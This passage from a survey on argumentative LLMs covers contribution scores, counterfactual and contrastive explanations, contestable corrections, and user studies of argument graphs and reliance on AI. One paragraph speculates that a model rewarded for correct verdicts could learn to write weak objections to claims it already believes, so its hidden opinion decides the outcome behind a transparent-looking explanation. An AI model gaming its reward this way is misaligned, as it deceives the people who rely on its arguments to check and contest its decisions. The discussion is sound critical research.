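Freedman and colleagues reply that accuracy does not measure the most important features of an ArgLLM, which are that its arguments determine its decision and that people can contest them. A slightly less accurate system could be the better choice if its users can spot and correct its mistakes.

On 100 medical claims, GPT-4o makes about 15 errors when it answers directly and about 26 as an ArgLLM with a neutral claim. A reviewer would have to fix 11 of those 26 errors, without overturning any of the 74 correct verdicts, to match the direct answers. With a scored claim, the ArgLLM makes about 17 errors, so two corrections would be enough. But that version's accuracy depends heavily on the claim's base score, the only part of the graph given without reasons.

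Deciding through arguments is therefore most attractive when the arguments already exist outside the model, as in a debate or a case file. In that setting, Han and colleagues' method was no less accurate than the same model answering directly, even with a neutral claim, though a specialised decision model still did better.

When the model has to invent the arguments, another option is to train it to write better ones. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) does this with rewards based on the gradual semantics. It allows any number of supporters and attackers in a single layer, and its verdict can be true, false or "uncertain". It keeps the claim's base score at 0.5, so the arguments alone decide the verdict. But if the rewards favour correct verdicts, the model could learn to write weak objections to claims it already rates as true. Its unexplained opinion would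 then still decide the verdict, through the choice of arguments instead of the claim's base score.

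## Finding the decisive argument and correcting it

The website that Dejl and colleagues built for argumentative LLMs allows up to 72 arguments below a claim. Readers who see every argument and its strength still don't know which ones produced the verdict or what would have changed it. Strength doesn't reliably show this, because a strong argument can be several links away from the claim and barely affect it. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest extracting smaller explanations from large graphs, so that people only have to check the parts that matter most.

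### Three ways to credit an argument

In the loan example, DF-QuAD raises the claim that the applicant will repay from 0.5 to 0.75. Nine years in the same job (s) support the claim, two missed payments (a) attack it, and the failure of the bank's payment system (b) attacks a. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, compare several ways to measure how much each argument contributed to such a result. The main ones are:

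- **Removal.** Delete the argument, recalculate the claim, and subtract the new strength from the old one.
- **Gradient.** Change the argument's base score by a tiny amount, and divide the resulting change in the claim by that amount.
- **Shapley value.** Add the arguments to the claim one at a time, note how much each one changes it, and average over every possible order. SHAP does the same with features.

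The claim's strength would be 0.35 without s, 0.9 without a, and 0.6 without b. Subtracting these figures from 0.75 gives the removal scores. The Shapley value of a is its average effect over all the orders in which the arguments can be added. Adding a lowers the claim's strength by 0.15 if b is already in the graph and by 0.30 if it is not. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the average is −0.225.

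| Argument | Removal | Gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| s: nine years in the same job | +0.40 | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| a: two missed payments | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.225 |
| b: payment system was down | +0.15 | +0.30 | +0.075 |
| Sum | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.25 |

All three methods put s first, but they differ on the other two arguments. Removal gives a and b the same weight, the gradient puts b ahead, and the Shapley value makes a three times as important as b. Only the Shapley values add up to the 0.25 by which the claim rose. An officer who reads that the outage was "the second most important reason" would need to know which method produced the ranking.

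The methods differ because they are meant for different questions. Removal is right for an officer who suspects that the outage never happened and wants to know how the claim would look without it. The gradient suits an officer who accepts the argument but doubts its exact score. The Shapley value divides the credit for the result, which is useful in a written summary but can't be used to predict the effect of a particular correction.

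Kampik and colleagues turn these expectations into formal principles and check them for five gradual semantics. For DF-QuAD, the results are:

| Principle | Removal | Gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument with no route to the claim scores 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| If the claim has moved from its base score, some argument has a score other than 0 | no | no | yes |
| The scores add up to the claim's total change | no | no | yes |
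| The sign shows what removing the argument would do | yes | no | no |
| The sign shows what a small change in base score would do | no | yes | no |

The second row fails when reasons duplicate each other. Suppose two supporters, each with a strength of 1, raise a claim from 0.5 to 1 under DF-QuAD. Deleting one supporter or slightly changing its score leaves the claim at 1. Removal and the gradient therefore both assign each supporter a contribution of 0, and the claim's rise seems to have no cause. The Shapley value assigns each supporter 0.25. Quadratic energy avoids this problem because every supporter adds to the claim's strength.

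No method can satisfy the last two rows at once. In a version of an example by Kampik and colleagues, one report supports three arguments with base scores of 0. One argument supports the claim and the other two attack it. If the report has a score of 0.6, so do all three arguments. The attackers combine to 0.84, and the claim falls from 0.5 to 0.38. Deleting the report would return the claim to 0.5, so the report's contribution measured by removal is −0.12. But raising the report's score slightly would raise the claim's score, because at a report score of 1 both sides reach their maximum and cancel out, so the gradient is +0.10.

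Scores for single arguments can also mislead when arguments work together. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which removing either of two arguments strengthens a claim, but removing both weakens it. Each argument scored alone therefore seems to count against the claim, although the pair supports it. Two references for a tenant could have this effect. Suppose either one is enough to prove that the tenant pays on time, but each also mentions a different debt. Dropping one reference removes a debt and keeps the proof, while dropping both loses the proof. Naudot and colleagues therefore define scores for whole sets of arguments, such as everything one participant contributed to a debate.

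These reversals can occur only when an argument reaches the claim by several routes. In a tree, every argument pushes the claim in one direction only, so the three methods may give different sizes for its effect but not opposite signs. This is a good reason to use trees in systems for ordinary users. The methods also differ in how much computation they need. An exact Shapley calculation evaluates the claim for every subset of the arguments, which means 8 small graphs in the loan case but about 5 × 10²¹ for a graph with 72 arguments. Removal needs only one recalculation per argument.

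### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different verdict. If the claim counts as true above 0.5, its strength has to fall by 0.25 for the verdict to flip. Dividing 0.25 by each gradient shows how far each base score would have to move:

- s would have to fall by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3.
- a would have to rise by 1.0, but it is already at 0.6 and cannot exceed 1.
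- b would have to fall by 0.83, but it only has 0.5 to lose.

So s is the decisive argument, the only one that can reverse the verdict by itself. Even proof that the outage never happened would leave the claim at 0.6. Someone who doubts the loan should check the employment record before the bank's server logs. The other two arguments can reverse the verdict only together. If the outage is disproved and the missed payments get a score of 1, the claim drops to 0.4.

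This shortcut works because, in this graph, the claim's strength changes linearly with any one score. In other graphs, the gradient is accurate only for small changes, so a program has to search for the answer. There are usually many answers, and the smallest change is not always the most plausible in real life.

Contrastive explanations, which Yin and colleagues introduced in September 2026, show why a claim beat a particular rival rather than just why it was accepted. They score each argument by subtracting its contribution to the rival from its contribution to the winning claim. In the paper's animal example, stripes and a diet of plants both support "zebra". The diet also supports "horse", but stripes attack it. With every base score at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives "zebra" 0.875 and "horse" 0.5. By the removal method, stripes raise "zebra" by 0.125 and lower "horse" by 0.25, so their contrastive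 score is +0.375. The diet raises "zebra" by 0.125 and "horse" by 0.25, so its score is −0.125. An ordinary explanation of "zebra" would rate the two features as equally important.

Yin and colleagues tested this on the COMPAS data, which describe defendants and rate their risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. They planted a racial bias by moving about 70% of the African-American defendants in the low group to medium, and about 70% of those in the medium group to high. They then trained a small neural network on the altered data and translated it into a graph. The network rated one African-American defendant medium, but changing only the defendant's race changed the rating to low. In the ordinary explanation of "medium", race had the smallest score of the eight features, at −0.02. In the explanation of why the rating was medium and not low, it had the largest, at 0.28.

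The likely reason is that medium is the middle category. Race pushed this defendant up from low to medium but also from medium towards high, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Across 141 defendants whose rating depended on race in the same way, the average rank of race among the eight features rose from 5.2 to 2.6. But someone has to ask about the right alternative, and an auditor who did not already suspect a bias might never have compared medium with low.

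A contrastive explanation also holds the gradual semantics fixed. In Yin and colleagues' running medical example, quadratic energy gives anti-viral drugs 0.36 and antibiotics 0.24, and the contrastive scores attribute most of this gap to the positive PCR test and the diagnosis of viral pneumonia. Under O-QuAD, both treatments score 0.40. The choice of semantics is therefore part of why anti-viral drugs came first, but contribution scores don't show this because they cover only arguments.

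### Disputes and dialogues

Dispute trees offer another way to select arguments, besides scores. A dispute tree arranges part of a graph as a debate between a proponent and an opponent, with the proponent's claim at the top. The tree shows all the attacks on each of the proponent's arguments below that argument, and one reply below each of the opponent's arguments. The case-based systems described earlier explain their decisions with disputes of this kind, and Čyras, Kampik and Weng proposed dispute trees for quantitative graphs in 2022.

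In the short dispute over the loan, the proponent states that the applicant will repay, the opponent objects that two payments were missed, and the proponent replies that the bank's system was down. This is easier to follow than a table, but it leaves out the applicant's nine years in one job, which is the argument that decides the case. That argument attacks no other, so a tree built only from attacks omits it. The exchange also makes the reply seem to settle the matter, although it only halved the objection's strength.

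In a dialogue, the user chooses what to see. An officer who asks why the system predicts repayment is shown the nine years in one job. If the officer then asks about the missed payments, the system shows the outage and can add that nobody has confirmed it. No one has to read 72 arguments, but the order in which the system presents them determines which ones most people never reach. That order depends on the scoring method. After s, a system that uses gradients would show the outage, while one that uses Shapley values would show the missed payments.

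### What a correction is guaranteed to do

Once a person has found an argument they disagree with, they need some assurance that changing it will have a sensible effect. A user can object to a chatbot's answer in a new message, but Freedman and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the intended result. For argument graphs, they define two properties that would provide such a guarantee:

- **Base score contestability.** Raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never raises it.
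- **Argument relation contestability.** Adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

They prove that DF-QuAD has both properties in trees of any size. In one of their examples, an ArgLLM wrongly labelled a claim false because of an attacking argument with a base score of 0.9. A user who notices the fallacy in that argument can lower its score to 0.5, which changes the label to true.

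A correction cannot move the claim in the wrong direction, but it may not move it at all. If the officer confirms the outage and b rises to 1, the missed payments have no strength left, so changing their base score from 0.6 to 0 or 1 does not affect the claim. Quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of the properties, in which the claim always moves unless it is already at 0 or 1. The officer would then see every change affect the claim, but a small move, such as from 0.546 to 0.55, does not alter a decision.

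The properties also don't guarantee that a correction is right. The calculation uses only the scores, so the properties hold whether someone removes a false objection or a true one. If anything, a graph that responds reliably makes it easier to get a wrong answer on purpose. The proof also covers only trees, where each argument has a single path to the claim. If the outage had also damaged the employment records, confirming it could either help or hurt the claim.

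*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a workflow in which language model agents argue about how to label industrial records, and a human steward can reject, change or add arguments before anything is saved. In its invented warranty case, the agents disagree about whether an air handler has a drifting sensor or a loose damper linkage. The sensor diagnosis initially scores higher, at 0.907 to 0.839, partly because of a service bulletin about sensor drift. The steward notices that the bulletin covers different serial numbers, rejects that argument, and adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor did not help. The sensor diagnosis then falls to −1.016, leaving the linkage diagnosis with the higher score.

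By their formula, rejecting the bulletin would have been enough, since that alone lowers the sensor to about −0.04. Rejection has a large effect under this rule because an argument with a base score of 0 and no links still has a strength of 0.5. A steward who set the bulletin's score to 0 might think it was gone, but it would keep much of its influence. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge that being able to audit a record does not make it correct, and that nobody has measured how their workflow affects decision quality.

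After several corrections, it can be unclear which one changed the outcome. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2024) address this in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* with an example about whether to buy or sell a commodity. Their rule adds the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers. At first, selling leads by 4 to 2. Then the score of a market condition that favours buying doubles, a new argument attacks selling, and a second new argument supports the first and attacks the market condition. Buying now leads by 2 to 0.

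Either the change in the market condition or the argument against selling would have been *sufficient* on its own to end selling's lead, and it was *necessary* that at least one of them occurred. Only the argument against selling is a *counterfactual* explanation, because undoing it would put selling back in front, whereas undoing the change in the market condition would only produce a tie. Someone who wants the old ranking back can therefore dispute that argument.

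### Working backwards from the desired answer

A person may accept every argument in a graph and still object to how much one of them counts. For example, a film fan can agree that the acting is good but not care about acting. Such objections concern the weights on the graph's links. In 2025, Yin and colleagues developed a method for correcting these weights. The user specifies how strong the claim should be. The method calculates how sensitive the claim's strength is to each weight, adjusts all the weights slightly to bring that strength closer to the target, and repeats this until it is within 0.01 of the target.

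They first prove which target strengths are possible for the claim. The claim is strongest when every support has a weight of 1 and every attack a weight of 0. It is weakest when its direct attacks have a weight of 1, its direct supports have a weight of 0, and the remaining weights make its attackers as strong as possible. Every strength between these two extremes is attainable. For the loan, the range is 0.2 to 0.9 under DF-QuAD.

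The range of scores that a user can reach by changing weights can be narrow. In the paper's example, a film has a score of 0.827 and the user would prefer 0.3. But the published strengths imply that no weights could bring the score below about 0.78, because the arguments around the film are weak and most of its score comes from elsewhere. To reach 0.3, the user would have to change base scores or add arguments.

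On randomly generated graphs, with as many as 904 links in one setting, the method always reached its target. Yin and colleagues had set each target halfway between the lowest and highest attainable strengths, so a solution always existed. The test shows that the search works, but not that the new weights are sensible, because many different sets of weights produce the same strength. The method also adjusts all links at once, so a user who only wanted acting to count for less may find that the weights of the writing and the themes have changed too. Starting from the desired answer reverses the usual order of reasoning, which is harmless for matters of taste, such as films, but is a poor way to correct a diagnosis.

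### Corrections that carry over to other cases

All the corrections so far apply to a single graph. If a language model writes a new graph for each patient, it can repeat a mistake that was corrected for an earlier one. Dejl and colleagues designed ArgEval, the system mentioned earlier that recommends brain tumour treatments, to avoid this. It writes its graphs once and reuses them, so a correction made for one patient also applies to later ones. They call this global contestability, as opposed to local contestability.

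ArgEval builds its graphs from four clinical guidelines on glioblastoma. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, reads them in 67 sections and lists 179 treatments. Dejl and colleagues kept the nine that were not combinations and appeared in at least three guidelines. A model then writes and scores the arguments for each treatment, and turns the conditions attached to them into a form a computer can check.

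When a patient's description arrives, the language model only has to extract the relevant facts. Removing the arguments that do not apply and scoring the treatments do not require a language model.

For the test, Dejl and colleagues wrote 360 short descriptions of invented patients, covering every combination of four ages, three results on a genetic test, five levels of everyday functioning, three tumour locations and two sexes. They used rules reviewed by an oncologist to label each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, which gave 3,240 labels. A score matches "recommended" if it is 0.5 or higher, "not recommended" if it is 0.5 or lower, and "maybe recommended" if it is between 0.25 and 0.75. This standard is lenient, since a score of 0.49 matches both "maybe recommended" and "not recommended". A separate measure of whether the treatments are in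 the right order has a perfect score of 1.

The two comparison methods were direct scoring and an ArgLLM. In direct scoring, the model reads the guideline sections and the patient's description and outputs a number. The ArgLLM writes a new graph for every patient and treatment. The table shows the best version of each argumentative method and the worst version of ArgEval.

| Model | Method | Labels matched (%) | Ranking | Output tokens (millions) |
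|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Direct scoring | 87.8 | 0.958 | 6.6 |
| | ArgLLM, best | 86.8 | 0.963 | 19.9 |
| | ArgEval, best | 84.9 | 0.942 | 1.9 |
| | ArgEval, worst | 44.3 | 0.929 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | Direct scoring | 86.3 | 0.953 | 5.4 |
| | ArgLLM, best | 86.2 | 0.974 | 21.7 |
| | ArgEval, best | 88.2 | 0.977 | 1.4 |
| | ArgEval, worst | 62.8 | 0.896 | 1.4 |

At its best, ArgEval is about as accurate as the alternatives and much cheaper to run. Much of a model's running cost comes from the tokens, or pieces of text, that it generates. Even the most expensive version of ArgEval needed less than half as many output tokens as direct scoring, and about a ninth as many as the cheapest ArgLLM. The advantage would grow with more patients, because the graphs only have to be written once.

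The weak point is how much the results vary with the settings. Letting the model give each treatment its own base score, instead of starting each one at 0.5, lowered the label match by an average of 17 points with gpt-oss-20b and 13 with Qwen3. In claim verification, the same choice had usually helped. The difference probably arises because ArgEval's model scores a treatment before it receives the patient's details, and a treatment that is good in general can be wrong for a particular person.

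The other settings have no consistent effect. One of them gives the model a template of critical questions, such as whether the patient has any contraindications. With gpt-oss-20b, this template raised the match from 69% to 80% in one-layer graphs but lowered it from 85% to 70% in two-layer ones. With Qwen3, it lowered the match in one-layer graphs and raised it in two-layer ones. A hospital could not have known in advance which version to choose. Since there is only one result per setting, some of the variation may also come from chance differences in how the model wrote the graphs, because a single bad argument affects every patient it applies to.

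The same property makes corrections valuable. In a case study, Dejl and colleagues examined how a version of the system with middling results, which matched 80.1% of the labels, handled one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. The system correctly recommended a short course of radiotherapy. But it ranked a longer course and surgery, both unsuitable for this patient, above the drug temozolomide, which was suitable.

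The two mistakes had different causes. The graph for the longer course contained the objection that older patients usually do better with the short one, but four supporting arguments about the patient's good general condition outweighed it. Dejl and colleagues slightly raised the scores of the two attackers and lowered those of the supporters. The graph for surgery was sound, but when extracting the facts, the model missed that the listed contraindications apply to tumours in the thalamus. The researchers therefore clarified the descriptions of two facts it was meant to extract. Changing the base scores for surgery might also have fixed this patient's ranking, but it would have made surgery look worse for patients who should have it.

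With both corrections, the match over all 360 patients rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, a gain of about 250 labels. This was the best result with gpt-oss-20b, but only about three labels ahead of direct scoring. The ranking measure rose from 0.965 to 0.978.

The gain from one patient is this large partly because of how the test was built. A third of the invented patients have a tumour in the thalamus and half are 75 or older, so an error about either group is repeated dozens of times. Real patients differ in many more ways, so a typical correction would apply to fewer of them. The system's designers also made the corrections themselves, and they could see the correct labels. Dejl and colleagues leave tests with doctors to future work.

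Global corrections also spread mistakes. A doctor who lowers the score for surgery after one bad outcome changes the advice for every later patient to whom the argument applies, including the patients of colleagues who never saw the edit. Akhtar and Freeman propose, but have not yet built, a safeguard for a similar problem with precedents in their own workflow. Only verified decisions may become precedents, the name of the person who promotes each one is recorded, and withdrawing a precedent flags for review every decision that relied on it. A simpler check is already possible for ArgEval, because recalculating all the stored cases after an edit requires no language model unless the edit changes which facts the model extracts. A hospital could see which patients' recommendations would change before it accepts the correction.

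## Can people read argument graphs?

A doctor or loan officer can correct an argument graph only if they understand its links as the designers meant them. Experiments on how well people read diagrams of arguments have had mixed results. Researchers often assume that people will find this easy because they argue all the time, but reading a diagram of an argument is a different skill from arguing.

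### Whether people see the same links

Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, had people read invented conversations about flu vaccines, one about vaccinating hospital staff and one about vaccinating children. Each conversation grew over five stages. At every stage, participants rated how much they agreed with each statement and judged whether it was a reason for or against the earlier ones. They could also answer that two statements were related but they couldn't say how. Polberg and Hunter collected entries online until each conversation had 40 that passed checks on language, attention and comprehension. These 80 entries came from 69 people, 11 of whom did both conversations.

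One question was whether support is a separate relation or just a form of defence. In the hospital conversation, one speaker wants staff to have the vaccine, the other replies that a mask is enough, and the first answers that flu also spreads by touch. In 84% of answers, participants called the point about touch a reason for vaccinating staff. A framework with only attacks can explain this, because the point about touch attacks the point about masks and so defends vaccination. But in the other conversation, one speaker claims that the children's vaccine contains no mercury, then adds that it contains only stabilisers and perhaps traces of antibiotics. Participants called the second statement a reason for the first in 76% of answers, although nobody had challenged the claim about mercury and there was no attack to defend it from.

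This is good evidence that people need a support link to express what they see in a debate. It doesn't show that they distinguish support from defence, because the questionnaire covered both with a single option, "reason for".

In the same data, readers often disagreed about the links. At the end of the hospital conversation, one speaker says that the vaccine causes flu and the other says that it does not. Only 21 of 40 people marked the denial as a reason against the claim, and nine marked it as a reason for it. Only 12 people identified all the attacks the researchers had intended at that stage, and seven did so at every stage. Most people noticed which statements were connected but mistook the type of connection or interpreted it differently from the researchers. Polberg and Hunter suspect that the task confused some participants.

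Other disagreements were reasonable. A later statement, that the vaccine contains the preservative thimerosal, was meant to contradict the claim that it contains only stabilisers and antibiotics. Some participants took thimerosal for a stabiliser, so they read the statement as support. Participants also relied on knowledge they never mentioned, and correct new information did not always change their minds. A reader can therefore follow every link in a graph and still reject its conclusion for a reason the graph does not contain.

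### What seeing the graph changes

Polberg and Hunter's participants never saw a graph. *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) tested whether seeing one helps. The participants were 98 master's students in Belgrade with no background in computer science or argumentation theory. After a short tutorial, 57 of them saw written arguments with a graph of the attacks, and 41 saw only the written arguments. In each of 16 tasks, they rated two to four arguments on a scale from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong).

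The researchers compared the ratings with principles from the theory of gradual semantics. One of these, anonymity, requires that an argument's strength depend only on its position in the graph. In one task, two historians disagree about the nationality of a painter's only wife, and a man called Roger says the painter had several wives. In another, two detectives disagree about which weapon Carla used to kill someone, and Carla's son says she is innocent. Both graphs have two arguments that attack each other and a third, so anonymity requires the same pattern of ratings in both tasks.

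Across five such pairs of tasks, an average of 64% of the graph group met this requirement, compared with 25% of the text group. The widest gap on any pair was 65% to 7%. Vesic and colleagues found that the graph group also complied more with the other principles. Within the graph group only, people who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, complied more with some of the principles.

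People can follow these principles and still judge arguments badly, though. Anonymity requires ignoring what the arguments are about, but a careful reader might well trust a detective's finding about a weapon more than a historian's guess from old letters. The QBAFs in most explanation systems have base scores so that two arguments in the same position can have different strengths. Maximality, another principle in the study, gives every unattacked argument full strength, which DF-QuAD does not. The graph also showed participants which arguments attack which, while the text group had to work this out. Polberg and Hunter's participants often disagreed about links, so some of the text group probably based their ratings on different links from those in the graph.

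A follow-up, *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, only partly replicated the result. Graphs again improved compliance, but not with two new principles. One of these was simple reinstatement, the idea that an argument becomes acceptable again when another argument defeats its attacker. The lack of benefit here is worrying because a loan officer needs this principle to see that the bank's outage helps the applicant. A brief tutorial improved performance on several principles, and participants who had no graph did better if they drew one themselves.

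Cramer and Guillaume looked at harder cases, using twelve frameworks of three to eight arguments, each shown as text and as a graph. The grounded extension and CF2, a rule that treats cycles of attacks differently, predicted people's judgements best. Some participants used a simple strategy that the grounded extension predicts very well. Many people who read the graph themselves therefore reach a conclusion close to the grounded extension's cautious verdict, even though that verdict seems unhelpful to someone who has to decide now.

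### Film recommendations and trust

An explanation system doesn't have to show users a graph. Rago summarises a 2021 study of film recommendations that presented argumentative explanations as text, a table or a conversation in which the user picks questions and the system answers from the graph. Users said they understood and trusted the recommender more after an explanation in any of the three formats. Their preferred format varied from person to person, as it had in a 2020 study. Rago expects preferences to matter even more when the stakes are high.

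The varied preferences are a fair reason to offer a choice of format. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because trust is useful only when it depends on the quality of the output. Users whose trust rises equally after good and bad recommendations become easier to mislead. To detect this, researchers must include outputs known to be wrong and count how often people reject them. This is difficult with films, since nobody can say in advance that a recommendation is mistaken. All three formats also used arguments, so comparing them cannot show whether arguments work better than another kind of explanation.

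### The same reasoning as a graph and as text

In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that does include wrong outputs. They first showed ten people, all daily users of language models, written rationales and simple graphs of those rationales. The participants complained that reading nodes with full sentences was like reading the text again, that they couldn't tell what the lines meant, and that there were too many nodes. One suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five nodes each. That would be at most 20 nodes, far fewer than the website for argumentative LLMs allows.

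The resulting tool, Graphionale, shortens each node to a few words and shows the full sentence when the user hovers over it. Colours and line styles distinguish supports from objections, and users can expand or collapse branches. A language model writes an argument map for an answer. The tool then turns that map into both a graph and ordinary text with headings and bullet points, so the two versions contain the same reasoning.

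In the main study, 204 people each answered 15 questions. About half got verbal problems, such as working out from a timetable when someone could have visited a park, or tracking seven objects as people swap them. The others got visual puzzles, in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Each participant saw rationales only as graphs or only as texts. For each question, they gave a first answer, read the rationale and then gave a final answer. The system made no separate recommendation, because earlier experiments suggest that people think more analytically without one. Five of the 15 rationales supported a wrong answer.

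Wang and colleagues measured how well people's final answers matched the quality of the rationales. Over-trust is the share of wrong rationales that people followed, and under-trust is the share of correct ones that they rejected. Error correction is the share of wrong rationales that they rejected in favour of the right answer. Appropriate trust is the share of all questions on which people followed a correct rationale or rejected a wrong one. The table shows the difference that graphs made compared with text, in percentage points for the first four rows and in points on a seven-point scale for the last two.

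| Measure | Verbal problems | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | about +3 | −17 |
| Over-trust | −14 | about +11 |
| Under-trust | about +3 | +19 |
| Error correction | +13 | −23 |
| Satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Perceived workload | +0.53 | +0.94 |

The entries marked "about" follow from the interaction effects that Wang and colleagues report, and were not statistically significant.

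On verbal problems, graphs helped people catch wrong reasoning, mostly on hard questions, where over-trust fell by 20 points and error correction rose by 18. Each participant saw four hard questions with a wrong rationale, so the graph prevented slightly less than one mistake per person. The study found no benefit on easy questions, but each person saw only one with a wrong rationale, too few to rule out a benefit. A third of all rationales were wrong, and the advantage would shrink with a more reliable AI, because graphs did little to improve appropriate trust overall.

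On visual puzzles, graphs led to worse decisions than text at both levels of difficulty, yet people rated them as more satisfying, engaging and helpful. On verbal problems, graphs led to better decisions, but people rated them as less satisfying and harder to use. Each person used only one format, so nobody compared the two directly. Even so, a company that chose its design by user satisfaction would have picked the format that led to worse decisions.

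Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to whether the diagram's structure matches the problem's. In a verbal problem, each node is a logical step and each link is a dependence between steps, so a reader can check them one by one. A visual puzzle requires comparing shapes, but the graph replaces the shapes with statements about them, so the reader has to keep the picture in mind while translating the statements back into it. Participants asked for highlighting in the puzzle itself, including 27% of those given text.

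The mismatch between ratings and decisions needs a separate explanation. On verbal problems, the graph made errors easy to see, and people who noticed an error trusted the tool less. One participant reported losing confidence in the AI after finding a single wrong step. On visual puzzles, Wang and colleagues think the tidy structure made people feel that they understood, and that people relied on this feeling instead of checking. As evidence, they note that people spent 28 seconds per question with graphs and 37 with text.

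The data only partly support the second half of this account, that the graphs made weak reasoning look convincing. The clearer changes were that people rejected more correct rationales and, when a rationale was wrong, found the right answer less often. They also followed wrong rationales more often, which should have been the main effect if weak reasoning had looked convincing, but this increase was not reliable. The results look more like people being unable to use the graphs than believing them too easily.

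The effect of graphs also varied with how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, which was measured before the study with a short *need for cognition* scale. On verbal problems, graphs reduced over-trust by about 20 points among people with high scores and made no reliable difference among the rest. Wang and colleagues infer that a graph helps only readers who put in the effort. However, across the whole study, people with higher scores also rejected more correct rationales when they had graphs, and scores did not significantly change the graphs' effect on appropriate trust. For these readers, the graphs may have encouraged general suspicion as much as careful checking.

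Wang and colleagues recommend that designers cut graphs down to the nodes that affect the decision and let users open further branches if they want. Among participants given graphs, 18% of those solving verbal problems complained about complicated branching. Participants rated the expandable branches most helpful, at 5.7 out of 7, followed by the colours at 5.6 and the shortened text at 5.5. These are sensible starting points, but the study never varied the number of nodes or tested the graphs with a feature removed. The evidence for each is therefore users' ratings, and such ratings favoured the worse format on visual puzzles.

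The study also differs from the loan case. Its questions had one right answer that a reader could reach by logic, and its graphs had no base scores or strengths. A reader of the loan graph has to judge whether two missed payments should outweigh nine years in one job, which is harder than checking whether a step follows logically.

### Arguing with the machine

Letting a person open branches is a small step towards a conversation. Rago and colleagues went further in 2023 by proposing exchanges between a machine and a person through a shared graph. Each side also has a private QBAF with its own base scores. A side is in favour of the claim if the claim's strength in its private graph is above 0.5, and against it if below 0.5. The exchange begins when the two disagree and succeeds if they come to agree.

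The framework can be used to compare strategies for choosing which arguments to give. A *shallow* machine gives its strongest direct reasons all at once, as in most explanations. A *greedy* machine gives its strongest remaining relevant argument at each turn. A *counterfactual* machine uses its own graph to calculate which added argument would change the claim's strength most.

In one example, the claim has a strength of 0.336 for the machine and 0.712 for the human. The human can attack the machine's main objection with an argument of strength 0.6, or support a reason in favour with an argument of strength 0.5. The weaker argument ends the disagreement by raising the machine's score to 0.546, while the stronger one raises it only to 0.42, which is not enough.

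Rago and colleagues tested the strategies in simulations, with no human participants. The "human" was a program with randomly chosen arguments and base scores. To imitate confirmation bias, the researchers subtracted a fixed amount, usually 0.2, from the score it gave to each new argument. They ran 1,000 exchanges for each setting:

| Machine's strategy | Score it gives the human's arguments | Disagreements resolved (%) | Share of these won by the machine (%) |
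|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, up to four arguments, silent human | – | 8.6 | 100 |
| Greedy | 0 | 18.8 | 79.3 |
| Greedy | 0.5 | 42.2 | 31.5 |
| Greedy | 1 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| Counterfactual | 0.5 | 48.4 | 41.5 |

Two-way exchanges resolved more disagreements than one-way explanations, mainly because the machine could also revise its position. But the measure counts any agreement, regardless of who was right. The machine that resolved the most disagreements did so by accepting everything the human told it. A persuasive strategy will also work just as well when the machine's output is wrong.

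The simulations also assume that when both sides know two arguments, they agree on whether one attacks or supports the other. Rago and colleagues leave the effect of this assumption on real conversations to future work. The effect could be large, since almost half of the participants in Polberg and Hunter's study did not mark a flat denial as a reason against the claim it denied.

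## Do people judge AI outputs better with reasons for and against?

Rago and colleagues could not test whether reasons for and against improve people's judgement, because that takes experiments with real people and they simulated the human side of their exchanges.

### What a fair test needs

A study of whether reasons for and against help people judge AI outputs has to include some wrong outputs. If the AI is always right, people do best by accepting everything, so the most persuasive explanation will look like the best one.

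A study of explanations also needs a group that sees only the AI's answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people ten visual puzzles each. People without help solved 24.6%. Four other groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities for each option. They solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Without the answer-only group, the explanations would have appeared to cause a gain of about 30 points that came from the answers.

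Over-reliance and under-reliance need separate measures because overall accuracy can hide them. Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. People who accept every answer get 70 right, but so do people who accept only 55 of the right answers and reject 15 of the wrong ones. The difference between these groups might matter a great deal to an employer.

Agreement with the AI is only a rough measure of reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person's first answer already matches the AI's, researchers can't tell whether that person relied on the AI. Many researchers therefore record people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice. But committing to a first answer can reduce over-reliance, so this method may change how much people rely on the AI.

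Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 peer-reviewed experiments since 2018 that objectively measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. They classed the effect of the tested design as positive in seven experiments, negative in five, and absent or not explicit in six. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22.

### Evidence for every option, without a recommendation

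Le and colleagues ran the first controlled test of evaluative AI, which gives people evidence on each option but doesn't recommend one. In the main experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model's prediction was wrong for half of the houses. One group saw the prediction and the evidence behind it. A second group saw only that evidence, without being told which price it referred to. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

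| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong (%) | 73.9 | 54.2 | 53.3 |
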